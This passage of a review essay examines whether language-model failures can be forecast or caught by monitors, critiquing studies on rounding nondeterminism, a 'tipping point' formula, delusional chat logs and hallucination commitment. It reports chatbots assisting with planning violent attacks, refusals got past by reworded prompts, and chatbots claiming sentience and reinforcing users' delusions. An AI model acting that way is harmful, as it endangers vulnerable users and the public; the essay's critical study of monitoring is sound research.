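The positive result is of little use to forecasters either. It doesn't specify how many labeled errors a detector needs, and it assumes that every label is correct. The detector also determines only whether the model ever produces a false statement, which every current model does. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a monitor can find where in an answer an error begins.

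### Different texts from the same prompt

Sceptics have a stronger case in practice, because a model can write different texts from the same prompt. One reason is that its words are sampled at random. But a formula generates the random numbers, and an operator who fixes the formula's starting value, or seed, gets the same numbers each time. Even without the seed, a monitor can read the model's probabilities before each draw. It can report a 27% chance that the next word will be "Vienna", but it can't predict the result of the draw.

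*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed doesn't remove differences caused by rounding. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 1, adjacent BF16 numbers are about 0.008 apart. Adding 0.0016 to 0.0027 and then adding 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding, but adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1. The order of these additions can change from run to run, as in the Thinking Machines experiment.

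In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect at temperature zero. They gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters the same mathematics and programming problems on 12 hardware setups. The setups differed in the type and number of processors and in the number of requests per batch. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the setups, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 competition problems and MATH500 has 500. FP32 is a more precise, 32-bit format.

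| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The two DeepSeek models write long chains of reasoning, which give small differences more chances to change a token. For the first model, over 90% of MATH500 examples diverged between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. At one near tie where the texts diverged, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

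The large variation on AIME'24 is partly due to the test's small size, which makes each problem worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, nearly all of the first model's texts diverged, but its accuracy varied by only about 1 point. So rounding can make the wording unpredictable while the failure rate stays almost the same. Individual answers may still have switched between right and wrong, since switches in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

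Some failures also recur even when the text varies between runs. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested agents that place medical orders by running them repeatedly on identical tasks. In 38 groups of runs, the verdict was the same every time even though the orders differed, and in 36 of these groups the agent failed all five runs. Someone could have predicted the later failures in those 36 groups from the first few runs, without knowing which orders the agent would place.

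A monitor can also identify many of the places where runs might diverge. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding has a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The choice between "France" at 73% and "Vienna" at 27% is in the sensitive range. When the model gives "France" a probability of 0.25%, rounding is very unlikely to change the outcome.

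Small changes to the prompt can affect the output more than rounding does. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, at temperature zero, produced about 24 distinct texts per 100 runs with the same prompt and about 57 with slightly varied prompts. A forecast made for one wording of a question may therefore not apply to another.

Operators can remove most rounding differences if they accept slower or more expensive service. Yuan and colleagues stored a model's weights in 16 bits but calculated in 32, which reduced divergence to less than 3.4% of examples and used 34% less memory than a full 32-bit version. The Thinking Machines fix lengthened one job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% with a later version, which also lets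 users fix the seed for each request.

### The comparison with weather

A system is chaotic if fixed rules determine its behavior but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. *Chaos in reason* (2026) applies this idea to language models. If an error starts at size $\varepsilon_0$ and grows at rate $\lambda$, it reaches a size $\Delta$ that ruins the forecast after a time

$$t^* = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}$$

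Chaos limits how far ahead a forecast can reach, but it doesn't make all forecasts impossible. In weather, for example, if forecast errors doubled every two days, measuring today's conditions ten times more accurately would extend the forecast by only 6.6 days. Meteorologists can still forecast tomorrow's rain, and they can estimate how many days it will rain next April, though not which days.

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, looked for chaos in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B by making tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. Some changes disappeared in the early layers, while others grew enormously relative to their original size. Most of these small steps in the input had no effect on the model's final state, but a few made it jump suddenly. Larger changes outweighed rounding errors, and the model then responded to the direction of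 the change.

The sensitivity matters most when two tokens are almost equally likely. Islam and colleagues started with the prompt "The capital of France is", which normally has a clear top token, and altered the numbers representing it until two tokens were nearly tied. When they then varied those numbers around that point in steps of one ten-billionth, the top token differed between about 16% of neighboring pairs of points. These results support a forecast that works in some places and fails in others, since the model is completely insensitive at most points and extremely sensitive at some.

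A language model is easier to forecast than the weather in one respect. An operator can copy the model exactly and repeat its arithmetic, so the forecast starts with no error, whereas nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly. Even when two runs compute slightly different scores, they usually choose the same token. Their texts stay identical until two candidate tokens score almost equally and the small difference changes which one is chosen. In the Thinking Machines experiment, the first 102 tokens were the same in all 1,000 runs, so any false statement in them would have appeared in every run.

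In another respect, a language model is harder to forecast than the weather, because a single token can change the direction of a text. Weather forecasts usually get worse gradually, but a forecast of a model's output that was accurate for 102 tokens may be useless at the next one.

### Untested prompts and short-lived models

Xu and colleagues note that nobody can test every input. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A monitor doesn't require exhaustive testing because it scores each prompt or answer when it arrives. It is hard to know how far to trust the score on an unfamiliar kind of prompt, since probes like those of Obeso and colleagues do worse on text unlike their training data. That is a good reason to doubt a monitor's stated error rate, but it doesn't show that a failing model gives no signs.

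Developers also replace models so quickly that a forecast can become outdated before anyone has finished testing it. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) describes a physics test that researchers gave to Google's Gemini 3 models. Google released the preview of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and deprecated it on March 9, 2026, so the researchers had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro when they wanted to repeat the test at a different temperature.

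Some patterns persisted after the replacement. Three questions that were difficult in the main study were still difficult in the repetition. A developer can also retrain a probe, or recompute the vectors in Johnson and Huo's formula, before releasing a new model. Having to repeat this work for each version is a burden for the developer and a much greater obstacle for outside researchers, who may not have access to the model's activations.

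### True and false statements from the same process

Another argument for scepticism concerns what there is to detect. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) argues that chatbots are designed to produce text that looks truthful, whether or not it is, and that this applies to their true statements as well as their false ones. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that shows no concern for the truth. The paper rejects the term "hallucination" because it suggests that the program has misperceived something and is trying to report it.

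Hicks and colleagues argue about how people should describe chatbots, but a sceptic can extend their argument to monitors. If the same process produces true and false statements, a monitor may have no internal change to detect. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. This doesn't affect the sceptic's argument, which depends only on the process being the same.

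A language model could do the same kind of calculation for a familiar fact and an unfamiliar one and still have different activations each time. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Azaria and Mitchell in which a small network learned to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. According to the 2026 paper, such results don't prove that activations add anything to what the output and its token probabilities already reveal. But a sign of unreliability in any of these would rebut the claim that there is nothing to find.

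The sceptic is right about some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that activations mainly show whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. False answers are easiest to detect when they have little connection to the question, and hard to detect when they come from the same recall process as correct answers.

The Curie example can illustrate both cases. Vienna has little to do with Marie Curie, so a model that writes "She died in Vienna" may be guessing, and its activations may show that it is. But she lived and worked in Paris for most of her life, so a model that writes "She died in Paris" may be using the same associations that let it correctly answer where she taught. The paper finds that errors of this kind are more common for well-known topics, where readers might expect a model to be most reliable.

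### Facts that change after training

Whether a model's statement is true depends on the world as well as on the model. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer until September 2024. Suppose a model trained on text from before her departure is asked who holds the post. Given the same prompt, it performs the same arithmetic and writes "Mira Murati" both before and after she leaves, but the answer is false once she has left.

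A monitor that relies only on the prompt and the model cannot tell these cases apart, because its inputs are the same in each case and so its score must be too. The same limit applies to Johnson and Huo's formula, however accurate it is about other failures. This is the only argument that rules out a forecast completely, but it applies only to statements whose truth can change while the model stays the same. It does not apply to repetition loops, which are failures whatever happens in the world.

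A monitor with outside information can do better. It could search for the current officeholder, or it could use the date and how long people typically hold such a post. If the post has a 25% chance of changing hands each year, a two-year-old answer has a 44% chance of being out of date. The monitor could give this warning before the model writes anything, and it could also identify the first token of the name as the place where the error would begin.

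## How the formula has fared against real models and conversations

Johnson and Huo's formula gives the most exact forecast of the four views, because it predicts the number of good outputs before the first bad one. When the theory appeared, George Washington University's press notice, *New Paper Explores Jekyll and Hyde Tipping Point in AI* (2025), presented it as a way to "pinpoint the moment" when output turns bad. Johnson and Huo have since compared the formula with real models and with records of real conversations. Their tests on real models mostly check whether a model tips at once or later, and their evidence from commercial chatbots doesn't check the timing at all.

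### Six small models and three prompts

In February 2026, Johnson and Huo tested six models with 124 million to 410 million parameters, two each from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI. They used three loaded questions, "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", which gave 18 cases across the six models. They also used a factual question about the capital of France as a control.

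For each question, the researchers built B and D from six phrases each, as described earlier, and averaged the vectors of the prompt and the model's first token to get A. They predicted an immediate tip if $A \cdot D$ was at least as large as $A \cdot B$. Otherwise, they computed n*.

They then scored each prediction by its class, immediate or delayed. The formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases, or in 15 of 16 after they excluded two close to the border. This score doesn't measure how close n* was. If the formula gave 2 and the model tipped after 40 good outputs, the prediction would still count as correct. In July, Huo and Johnson gave one numerical example, in which the estimate was 3.08 and three good outputs came before the first bad one, but one example can't show how large the errors usually are.

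In May, Johnson and Huo added Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, and reported 19 correct cases out of 21. The totals are consistent if the formula was right on all three new cases. The July paper repeats the 19 of 21. In the PNAS Nexus article, Johnson and Huo report that the formula was correct in 94% of non-ambiguous cases on six models, which matches the 15 of 16 from February. So the four publications appear to rest on largely the same cases. None of the seven models is a chatbot trained to follow instructions, and all date from 2023 or earlier.

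### Always guessing an immediate tip

Thirteen of the 18 cases tipped immediately. Johnson and Huo report that always predicting an immediate tip would therefore have been right 72% of the time, but their significance tests compare the formula with a coin toss, which is right half the time.

The choice of comparison makes a large difference. If a rule has a 13/18 chance of being right in each case, its chance of being right at least 16 times out of 18 is

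$$\sum_{k=16}^{18}\binom{18}{k}\left(\frac{13}{18}\right)^k\left(\frac{5}{18}\right)^{18-k} = 0.065 + 0.020 + 0.003 = 0.087$$

For a coin toss, the same calculation gives 172/262,144, or 0.0007. The second comparison looks decisive, but the first gives a value above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The May paper compares its result of 19 out of 21 only with a coin toss. A fairer comparison depends on how many of the three Pythia-12B cases tipped immediately, so the table gives both extremes.

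| Formula's score | Rule it is compared with | Chance that the rule does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 18 | Coin toss | 0.0007 |
| 16 of 18 | Right 13 times in 18 | 0.09 |
| 19 of 21 | Coin toss | 0.0001 |
| 19 of 21 | Right 13 times in 21 (no new case immediate) | 0.004 |
| 19 of 21 | Right 16 times in 21 (all new cases immediate) | 0.09 |

The last row is the more likely of the two extremes because, in a separate analysis of Pythia-12B, the flat-Earth prompt was firmly on the undesirable side in the final layers.

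All these calculations treat the cases as independent, which they aren't. The same three questions and the same phrases recur for every model, and the models come in pairs from three developers. All six models leaned toward D on the questions about the Earth and vaccines. Johnson and Huo give each of these results a p-value of 0.031, which is the chance that six coin tosses all come out the same. If each developer's two models count as one observation, there are only three tosses, and the chance rises to 0.25.

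The outcome may depend almost entirely on the question. If those 12 cases were among the 13 immediate tips, as the formula implies, then only one model tipped immediately on the question about hurting people. A rule that predicted an immediate tip for the first two questions and a delayed one for the third would have been right in 17 of the 18 cases, one more than the formula. This suggests that the test is closer to three independent observations than 18, although the rule isn't a fair comparison for the formula because nobody could have chosen it before seeing the results.

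The choice of phrases adds further uncertainty. When the researchers repeatedly redrew their six phrases at random, the 95% range for A's lean toward B or D included zero for many pairs of model and prompt. Another set of phrases could therefore have reversed some of the predictions.

### What counted as an observed tip

The main test in February lacked a separately measured outcome, which a test of a forecast needs. To find when a model tipped, Johnson and Huo let it write 300 tokens and, after each one, compared the average vector of the text so far with B and D. They recorded a tip at the first token where the dot product with D was at least as large as the one with B.

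For the first token, this is the same comparison that produced the forecast. If the average vector after one token has a dot product of 5.2 with D and 5.0 with B, the forecast and the observation are both an immediate tip, regardless of what the model wrote. Under these definitions, the formula can't be wrong about an immediate tip. If the 13 immediate cases were counted this way, only the other five tested the formula, and it was right about three of them.

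Johnson and Huo also ran a check that doesn't depend on the vectors. They split all the outputs, including those for the control question, into 704 sentences and had the commercial model Claude label each one as desirable or undesirable. Human labels matched Claude's every time. In 16 of the 18 cases, the sentence labels and the vectors led to the same conclusion about whether the output turned undesirable. In the other two, the vectors indicated D but every sentence was labeled desirable.

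This check is useful, but it was easy to pass. The reported results suggest that those two outputs were the only ones without an undesirable sentence. If so, predicting an undesirable sentence every time would also have scored 16 of 18. Off-topic and degenerate sentences counted as undesirable, and small models often fall into repetition when they write 300 tokens at temperature zero, so an undesirable sentence was likely whatever the question.

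Both disagreements involved negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its tokens with "The Earth is flat", so its vector lies close to D even though the sentence is true. This is a serious weakness for a monitor based on these vectors. Good answers to loaded questions often repeat a false claim to deny it, so the monitor could raise an alarm when a model corrects a user's mistake.

### Depth, architecture and temperature

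The May paper includes three experiments on how tipping arises. In the first, Johnson and Huo followed a flat-Earth prompt and sample phrases for B and D through the layers of Pythia-12B. At each layer, they computed the dot product of the prompt's average vector with $D - B$. It was slightly negative in the first few layers, which favors B, then turned positive and grew to 405 times its early size. The dot product grew at least 327-fold for prompts on the other contested topics, but only 25-fold for the question about the capital of France.

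This growth is hard to interpret because the starting values were close to zero, so even a moderate final value gives a large ratio. Dot products also grow when vectors get longer, even if their directions don't change. The control question makes length alone an unlikely explanation, but there was only one control. The experiment shows that the model's later layers separate the two kinds of answer for these prompts, as the theory requires, but not that the formula can predict when an answer will change.

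The second experiment, described earlier, tested a complete transformer block, and the tip usually moved from step 4 to step 5. Johnson and Huo conclude that the rest of the block hardly matters, but their breakdown shows that its parts have larger individual effects that partly cancel out. Adding only the path that copies each vector forward moved the tip from step 4 to step 2, and normalization then reversed most of that change. These effects might not cancel to the same degree in a trained model.

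The 50 runs also involved no text, and all used the same A, B and D, so they measure how sensitive one example is to noise. Even in this favorable setting, a forecast of three good outputs would usually have been wrong, because most runs produced four.

The third experiment varied the sampling temperature. Johnson and Huo expect a model's output to change as randomness increases, from frozen text that repeats itself, to intermittent switching, to complex switching, and finally to noise. They had Pythia-12B continue a flat-Earth prompt at temperatures from 0.01 to 1.1 and found these patterns in that order. Llama-3.1-70B gave a less orderly result on a similar prompt. Its output was intermittent at 0.1, complex at 0.2, frozen at 0.3 and 0.4, and noisy at 0.5, then complex and intermittent again, and noisy from 0.8 upward.

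To classify the patterns, a program grouped sentences that shared many short strings of characters and tracked how the output moved between groups. "The Earth is round" and "The Earth is flat" share many such strings, so this method can miss a change from true to false statements. The experiment therefore measures repetition and variety more than whether the content is good or bad. Text from almost any language model becomes more varied as the temperature rises. The return of frozen output in the Llama run is more distinctive, but it could be due to chance because there is only one pattern per temperature. The theory's equation for these patterns also has adjustable terms that allow many different sequences.

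### Harmful replies from commercial chatbots

The formula needs a model's internal vectors, which outsiders can't get for most commercial chatbots. Johnson and Huo therefore look for signs of their mechanism in published studies of chatbot behavior. In one, the Center for Countering Digital Hate found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 responses from ChatGPT-4o.

Johnson and Huo match four features of that study to parts of their formula:

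- Harmful content was more common for some topics than others, as it would be if each topic had its own vectors.
- Changing the prompt or its context could get past a refusal, which they compare to moving A toward D.
- Harm tended to become more severe once it had begun, which fits the prediction that each D strengthens the next.
- Repeating the same prompt gave mixed results, which they attribute to cases near the border.

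These matches fit the theory but do little to support it over others. If safety training works better on some topics than others, we would expect the first feature anyway, and random sampling alone would produce the last. Johnson and Huo describe the comparison as structural because the full conversations aren't public. They don't calculate when any response should have turned harmful.

Johnson and Huo made one calculation based on the study. For eight of its prompts, they wrote new phrases for B and D and used Pythia-12B to see which side each prompt favored. All eight favored D, and they report a p-value of 0.004, the chance of eight heads in eight coin tosses. But the study had chosen its prompts because they were risky. A method that gave D for every prompt would also score eight out of eight, so the test needed harmless prompts for comparison. The calculation also used one model's vectors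 to explain another model's behavior.

*Killer Apps*, a second report from the same campaign group, tested ten chatbots in March 2026. Researchers led each conversation through four stages toward planning a violent attack. According to Johnson and Huo, eight of the ten assisted in more than half of their responses. The rate was 100% for Perplexity, 97% for Meta AI and 31% for Claude. Johnson and Huo interpret the four stages as steadily adding content that favors D.

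That interpretation is reasonable, but the differences between chatbots are at least as striking. The same script got harmful answers every time from one chatbot and less than a third of the time from another. Johnson and Huo say that safety training moves the basins without removing the competition between them. To test that explanation, someone would have to measure the basins in several of these chatbots and predict how the chatbots would rank before seeing the results.

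### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

The largest body of evidence comes from people who felt a chatbot had harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 such users, many of whom came from a support group. Some users believed they had discovered new physics or that the chatbot was conscious, and one died by suicide while messaging with it. The researchers defined 28 labels, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient or a user expressing a delusion, and had a language model apply them to every message.

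Johnson and Huo used these labels to mark messages as undesirable. They then used 207,443 chatbot messages from 3,278 conversations to estimate how well three facts about the earlier conversation predicted whether the next chatbot message would be undesirable.

| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
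| User's last message was undesirable | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. An odds ratio is the factor by which a predictor multiplies those odds, so a ratio of 1 means the predictor has no effect. If the chance of an undesirable message is 20%, the odds are 0.25. An odds ratio of 4.73 raises the odds to 1.18, a chance of 54%.

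Johnson and Huo argue that this ordering confirms their theory. In the formula, earlier D content brings the tipping point closer, so the kind of content should matter more than the amount. They also found that undesirable chatbot messages followed one another more often than when the messages within each conversation were randomly shuffled.

The persistence was real but weak. The correlation between one chatbot message and the next was 0.09, compared with −0.07 after shuffling. There were enough messages to make the difference statistically clear, but 0.09 is far from the permanent switch that the single-head theory describes. Johnson and Huo's later versions allow good and bad output to alternate, which fits better but makes the theory harder to refute.

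These results don't test predictions of when a failure begins. The best predictor in the table is the share of earlier undesirable content, which is always zero before the first undesirable message in a conversation. So it can help predict only what happens after that message, although a forecast would be most useful before it. Johnson and Huo also acknowledge that the analysis tests a behavioral consequence of the theory, since it doesn't use the chatbots' vectors or calculate n*.

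### Other explanations for the pattern

Johnson and Huo reject the idea that one undesirable message tends to follow another only because a conversation, such as one about a conscious chatbot, usually stays on its subject for a while. They argue that if this were the reason, the user's last message would predict the next reply about as well as the whole history does.

That argument doesn't hold when the labels contain errors. A single message is a poor guide to the topic because its label may be wrong or it may be a brief aside. The share of undesirable content across 50 messages averages out many such errors. A persistent topic would therefore also make the history a better predictor than the last message.

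The odds ratios are also hard to compare. If 4.73 is the odds ratio for a history made up entirely of undesirable content versus one with none, then a rise of 30 percentage points in that content multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which is less than the effect of the user's last message. The order of the first two rows could therefore depend on the units, and their confidence intervals overlap.

Differences between users could produce the same result. Suppose a chatbot sends undesirable messages 10% of the time to one user and 60% of the time to another, and no message affects the next. A history full of undesirable content would still predict more of it, because that history more likely belongs to the second user. Johnson and Huo grouped the data by participant when they calculated their margins of error, but this doesn't remove such differences. Their shuffling test does, because it compares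 each conversation with rearranged versions of itself. But the test can't distinguish the effect of earlier content from the effect of a change of topic partway through the conversation.

Differences between users are especially important in this sample because the two most active users supplied almost half of the messages. One of them supplied 121,415, or 31% of the total. Moore and colleagues also excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusions. The results may therefore describe a few unusual histories, and they can't show how an ordinary conversation first goes wrong.

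The labeling could also create part of the pattern. The model that labeled each message could see the three messages before it. If seeing a delusion in an earlier message made the model more likely to find one in the next, the labels would be correlated even if the messages weren't. Moore and colleagues instructed the model to use the earlier messages only to clarify meaning, but its labels contained many errors. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, each tested for one label, the model applied the label 49 times, and a majority of human raters agreed with it in only 19 of those cases.

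Imitation of earlier text is another possibility, and is closer to what Johnson and Huo propose. Moore and colleagues found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and Sinha and colleagues showed experimentally that a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely. Earlier content probably does affect later messages in the Stanford logs, but many mechanisms could produce that effect, and the logs aren't evidence for a competition between two vectors in particular.

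The result for length is also less clear than it looks, because Johnson and Huo's estimate holds the share of undesirable content fixed. If long conversations go wrong because undesirable content builds up in them, this adjustment hides the effect. Johnson and Huo take the result as evidence against the idea that chatbots degrade simply because conversations become long. Moore and colleagues studied the reverse relationship, from content to length, and found that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The two findings are compatible, because conversations can last longer after such messages even if length doesn't cause the messages.

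In the theory's delayed regime, a model fails because its own good outputs accumulate, so a long run of good messages should make failure more likely. The logs show no overall effect of length, which also fits poorly with this part of the theory. Some of the conversations could still be in the delayed regime, since the estimate averages over many conversations and most may belong to other regimes.

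### A prediction dated eleven months earlier

Johnson and Huo describe the Stanford result as a prediction made in advance. They posted their formula in April 2025 and the chat logs paper appeared in March 2026, so they didn't design the original formula to fit these data. The formula did imply that earlier undesirable content should bring a failure closer.

But the 2025 formula doesn't specify an odds ratio or which of the 28 labels count as undesirable, so Johnson and Huo had to choose both for an analysis they published two months after the logs paper. Researchers often guard against choosing a favorable analysis by publishing a full plan before they see the data, and the 2025 preprint isn't such a plan. The prediction was also safe, since few people would expect a conversation full of delusions to make the next message more sensible. The logs were only a partly independent confirmation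 of the theory, because Moore and colleagues collected and labeled the messages independently but Johnson and Huo carried out the test.

In February, Johnson and Huo wrote that testing should eventually cover far more prompts, models and subjects, and that safety training might delay or prevent tipping for some of them. In July, they added that their mechanism doesn't describe every way a model can fail. Their supplement also discusses the uneven split between immediate and delayed cases and the dependence among cases, which are the two main problems with the score of 19 out of 21.

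### Tests by other researchers

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication or detailed critique of the tipping formula. The closest work is Bhattacharjee and Lee's study of GPT-2, which tests the spin picture behind the formula. They calculated how strongly each of GPT-2's 144 attention heads should favor a correct next word over a wrong one, then compared this with the whole model's preference on 20 factual prompts.

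The best head had a correlation of about −0.70 with the model's preference. The minus sign means that this head pushed toward the wrong word when the model as a whole favored the right one. Bhattacharjee and Lee consider the result strong evidence for the spin picture, but they picked this head because it had the strongest correlation of all 144. With only 20 prompts, the chance that at least one head would show a correlation this strong could be as high as about 10%, even if none of them had a real connection with the output.

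Bhattacharjee and Lee also switched off heads in GPT-2. On a prompt about what cows eat, the model already scored the wrong answer 0.85 points above the right one. Switching off the best head barely changed this gap, to 0.88, but switching off a head with a low correlation widened it to 1.72. They conclude that the output depends on many heads working together, in ways that change with the prompt. This is a problem for a formula that replaces all of them with a single effective head.

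Their study didn't measure when a good answer turns bad. Other researchers could do so at little cost, because all seven models in Johnson and Huo's tests are free to download. They would need many prompts, including some where the answer tips after a delay and some where it never tips. They could publish the value of n* for each prompt before generating the answers, then have readers who don't know the forecasts mark the first bad sentence. The results would show how far off the formula's predictions are and whether they are better than always guessing the most common outcome.

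## Does a failure begin at a point, and when is it settled?

Nobody can forecast a failure unless something settles the outcome before the failure appears in the text. That could be the prompt, a single sampled token, or many small steps.

We can compare these possibilities by tracking $q_t$, the chance that an answer will turn out wrong given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens. It starts at the failure rate for that prompt, $q_0$, and ends at 0 or 1. In the Curie example at temperature 1, counting only the error about her death, $q_t$ stays at 0.27 through "She died in". It then jumps to 1 if the model writes "Vienna" or to 0 if it writes "France". If the prompt settles the outcome, $q_0$ is close to 0 or 1. If one token settles it, $q_t$ makes a single large jump. If many steps settle it, $q_t$ changes gradually.

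When a model samples its tokens, the current value is always the average of the possible next values, weighted by the probability $p(w)$ of each next token $w$:

$$q_t = \sum_w p(w)\,q_{t+1}(w)$$

For the Curie answer, this is 0.27 = 0.27 × 1 + 0.73 × 0, so the direction of the jump is unpredictable. Greedy decoding does not sample tokens at random, so $q_t$ is 0 or 1 from the start, apart from rounding effects.

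### Sixty-one prompts, twenty completions each

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) sampled the same prompts repeatedly to look for the point where right and wrong answers diverge. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers, completed each of 61 prompts 20 times at temperature 0.7. Some prompts asked for facts or arithmetic. Others contained a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,") or mentioned something invented, such as the "Krasnov Effect". A program searched each completion for listed strings and marked it correct, hallucinated or neither.

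For 27 of the prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two hallucinated completions. When asked for the capital of Myanmar, it was right 3 times and wrong 17 times. Nine other prompts, eight of them about invented things, led to a hallucination every time. So in some cases, but not all, the prompt nearly determines whether the model hallucinates.

Going by the published counts, a forecaster who knew the exact hallucination rate for every prompt and always guessed the likelier outcome would correctly predict 85% of all completions. That figure drops to 73% on the 27 mixed prompts and to 50% on the Amazon prompt, where the completions split 10 to 10.

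Akarlar also tested whether these odds can be predicted from the model's state after it reads a prompt. A linear probe on layer 15 predicted the hallucination rates of prompts it wasn't trained on, with a correlation of 0.776. The probe seems to do this mostly by distinguishing between kinds of prompt. The correlation was only −0.05 among prompts about invented things and −0.20 among those with false premises. It was 0.45 among factual questions, but there were only 14 of these, so this could be chance.

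A simpler forecast, which predicts each prompt's rate from the average of the other prompts in its category, does better. It has a correlation of 0.84 on Akarlar's counts and doesn't require looking inside the model. The experiment supports the idea that the prompt determines how likely a failure is, but it gives little reason to think that the probe can rank two prompts in the same category.

To find where correct and hallucinated outputs diverge, Akarlar compared next-token probabilities in up to six correct and six hallucinated runs of each prompt. The probabilities were identical before the first token was generated. They differed clearly after the first token in 23 of the 25 prompts analyzed, and after the second in the other two. Akarlar concludes that the model commits to a hallucination at the first generated token.

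The data don't fully support this conclusion. The groups had to agree at the start because the same model was reading the same prompt, and they were almost bound to differ once the runs contained different words. Two groups of correct runs with different opening words would diverge too, and Akarlar reports no such comparison. The prompts also call for short completions, often a name, so the first token may already be part of the error. For the capital of Myanmar, the first token that separates "Naypyidaw" from "Yangon" settles the answer almost by definition. The finding may not apply to an error in the tenth sentence of a long answer.

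### Swapping states between a right and a wrong run

Activation patching tests whether an internal state causes an output or only accompanies it. Akarlar took a correct and a hallucinated run of the same prompt and stored the residual stream at every layer and step. Akarlar then repeated one run and, at the position of the first generated token, replaced the vector at one layer with the vector from the other run. The remaining layers and all later tokens followed from the altered state, while the words already written stayed the same.

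Inserting a hallucinated state at layer 20 made 21 of 24 correct runs (87.5%) go wrong. Inserting a correct state into hallucinated runs worked best at layer 24, where it corrected 8 of 24 (33.3%). Akarlar interprets this difference as a sign that hallucination is a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave.

Those figures come from the best of 28 layers, and each is based on 24 trials, three for each of eight prompts. If every layer had a true repair rate of 16%, the average, the best of 28 would still repair at least 8 of 24 runs more than half the time. Similarly, if every layer truly spoiled 68.5% of runs, also the average, the highest of the 28 rates would reach 87.5% more than half the time. Akarlar acknowledges that the results for the best layers are exploratory.

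Three of the paper's experiments include a swap at layer 20 on the first generated token, so they also provide an accidental check on the noise.

| Experiment | Correct runs spoiled | Hallucinated runs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing layers | 87.5% | 20.8% |
| Comparing steps | 58% to 67% | 29.2% |
| Comparing one to four patched steps | 58.3% | 12.5% |

In the last experiment, patching four steps in a row instead of one raised the repair rate from 12.5% to 33.3%. Akarlar takes this as evidence that steering a model out of a hallucination requires intervening over several steps. But patching a single step had a repair rate of 29.2% in another experiment, so most of the increase could be noise.

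The average gap between 68.5% and 16.0% is too large to dismiss in this way, but it may have a simpler cause. When Akarlar sampled the same prompts again without any swap, only 10.4% of the completions were correct. A swap that only made the model answer afresh would therefore spoil most correct runs and repair few wrong ones. Akarlar checked for this only in repairs, where a correct state from an unrelated prompt repaired 12.5% of hallucinated runs. Akarlar did not test how often an unrelated state, or a state from another correct run, spoils a correct run. Without that test, the asymmetry may show only that these prompts usually lead to wrong answers.

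### Forking tokens

A more direct way to find when an outcome is settled is to return to each token of a finished answer and sample new continuations from there. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, using GPT-3.5 on 30 questions from each of seven tasks. The model first wrote a greedy answer. At every position in that answer, the researchers took each possible next token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from it. The share of continuations that reach each final answer, weighted by probability, shows how the likely outcome changes along the text.

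A statistical model was then used to detect sudden breaks in this curve by fitting it with straight segments and comparing a fit without breaks to fits with one or more. The share of questions with a clear break ranged from 0% on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task of joining the last letters of names. It was 43% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 27% on a set of school mathematics problems.

One question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when the model named Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. After that, almost every continuation ended with Sara. As in the Curie example, the token that settled the outcome was also the start of the error, so no warning could come between them.

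An answer to a physics problem went wrong just as late. The model correctly calculated 8.9, but it then gave "9" a 54% chance of being the next digit and "8" a 29% chance, and wrote 9.8.

Other forks occur at tokens that look harmless. In one mathematics problem, writing an opening parenthesis instead of "by" changed the most likely final answer from $504 to $3,528, although both were wrong. When a fork comes before any visible error, a monitor has a chance to detect the change in odds before the error appears.

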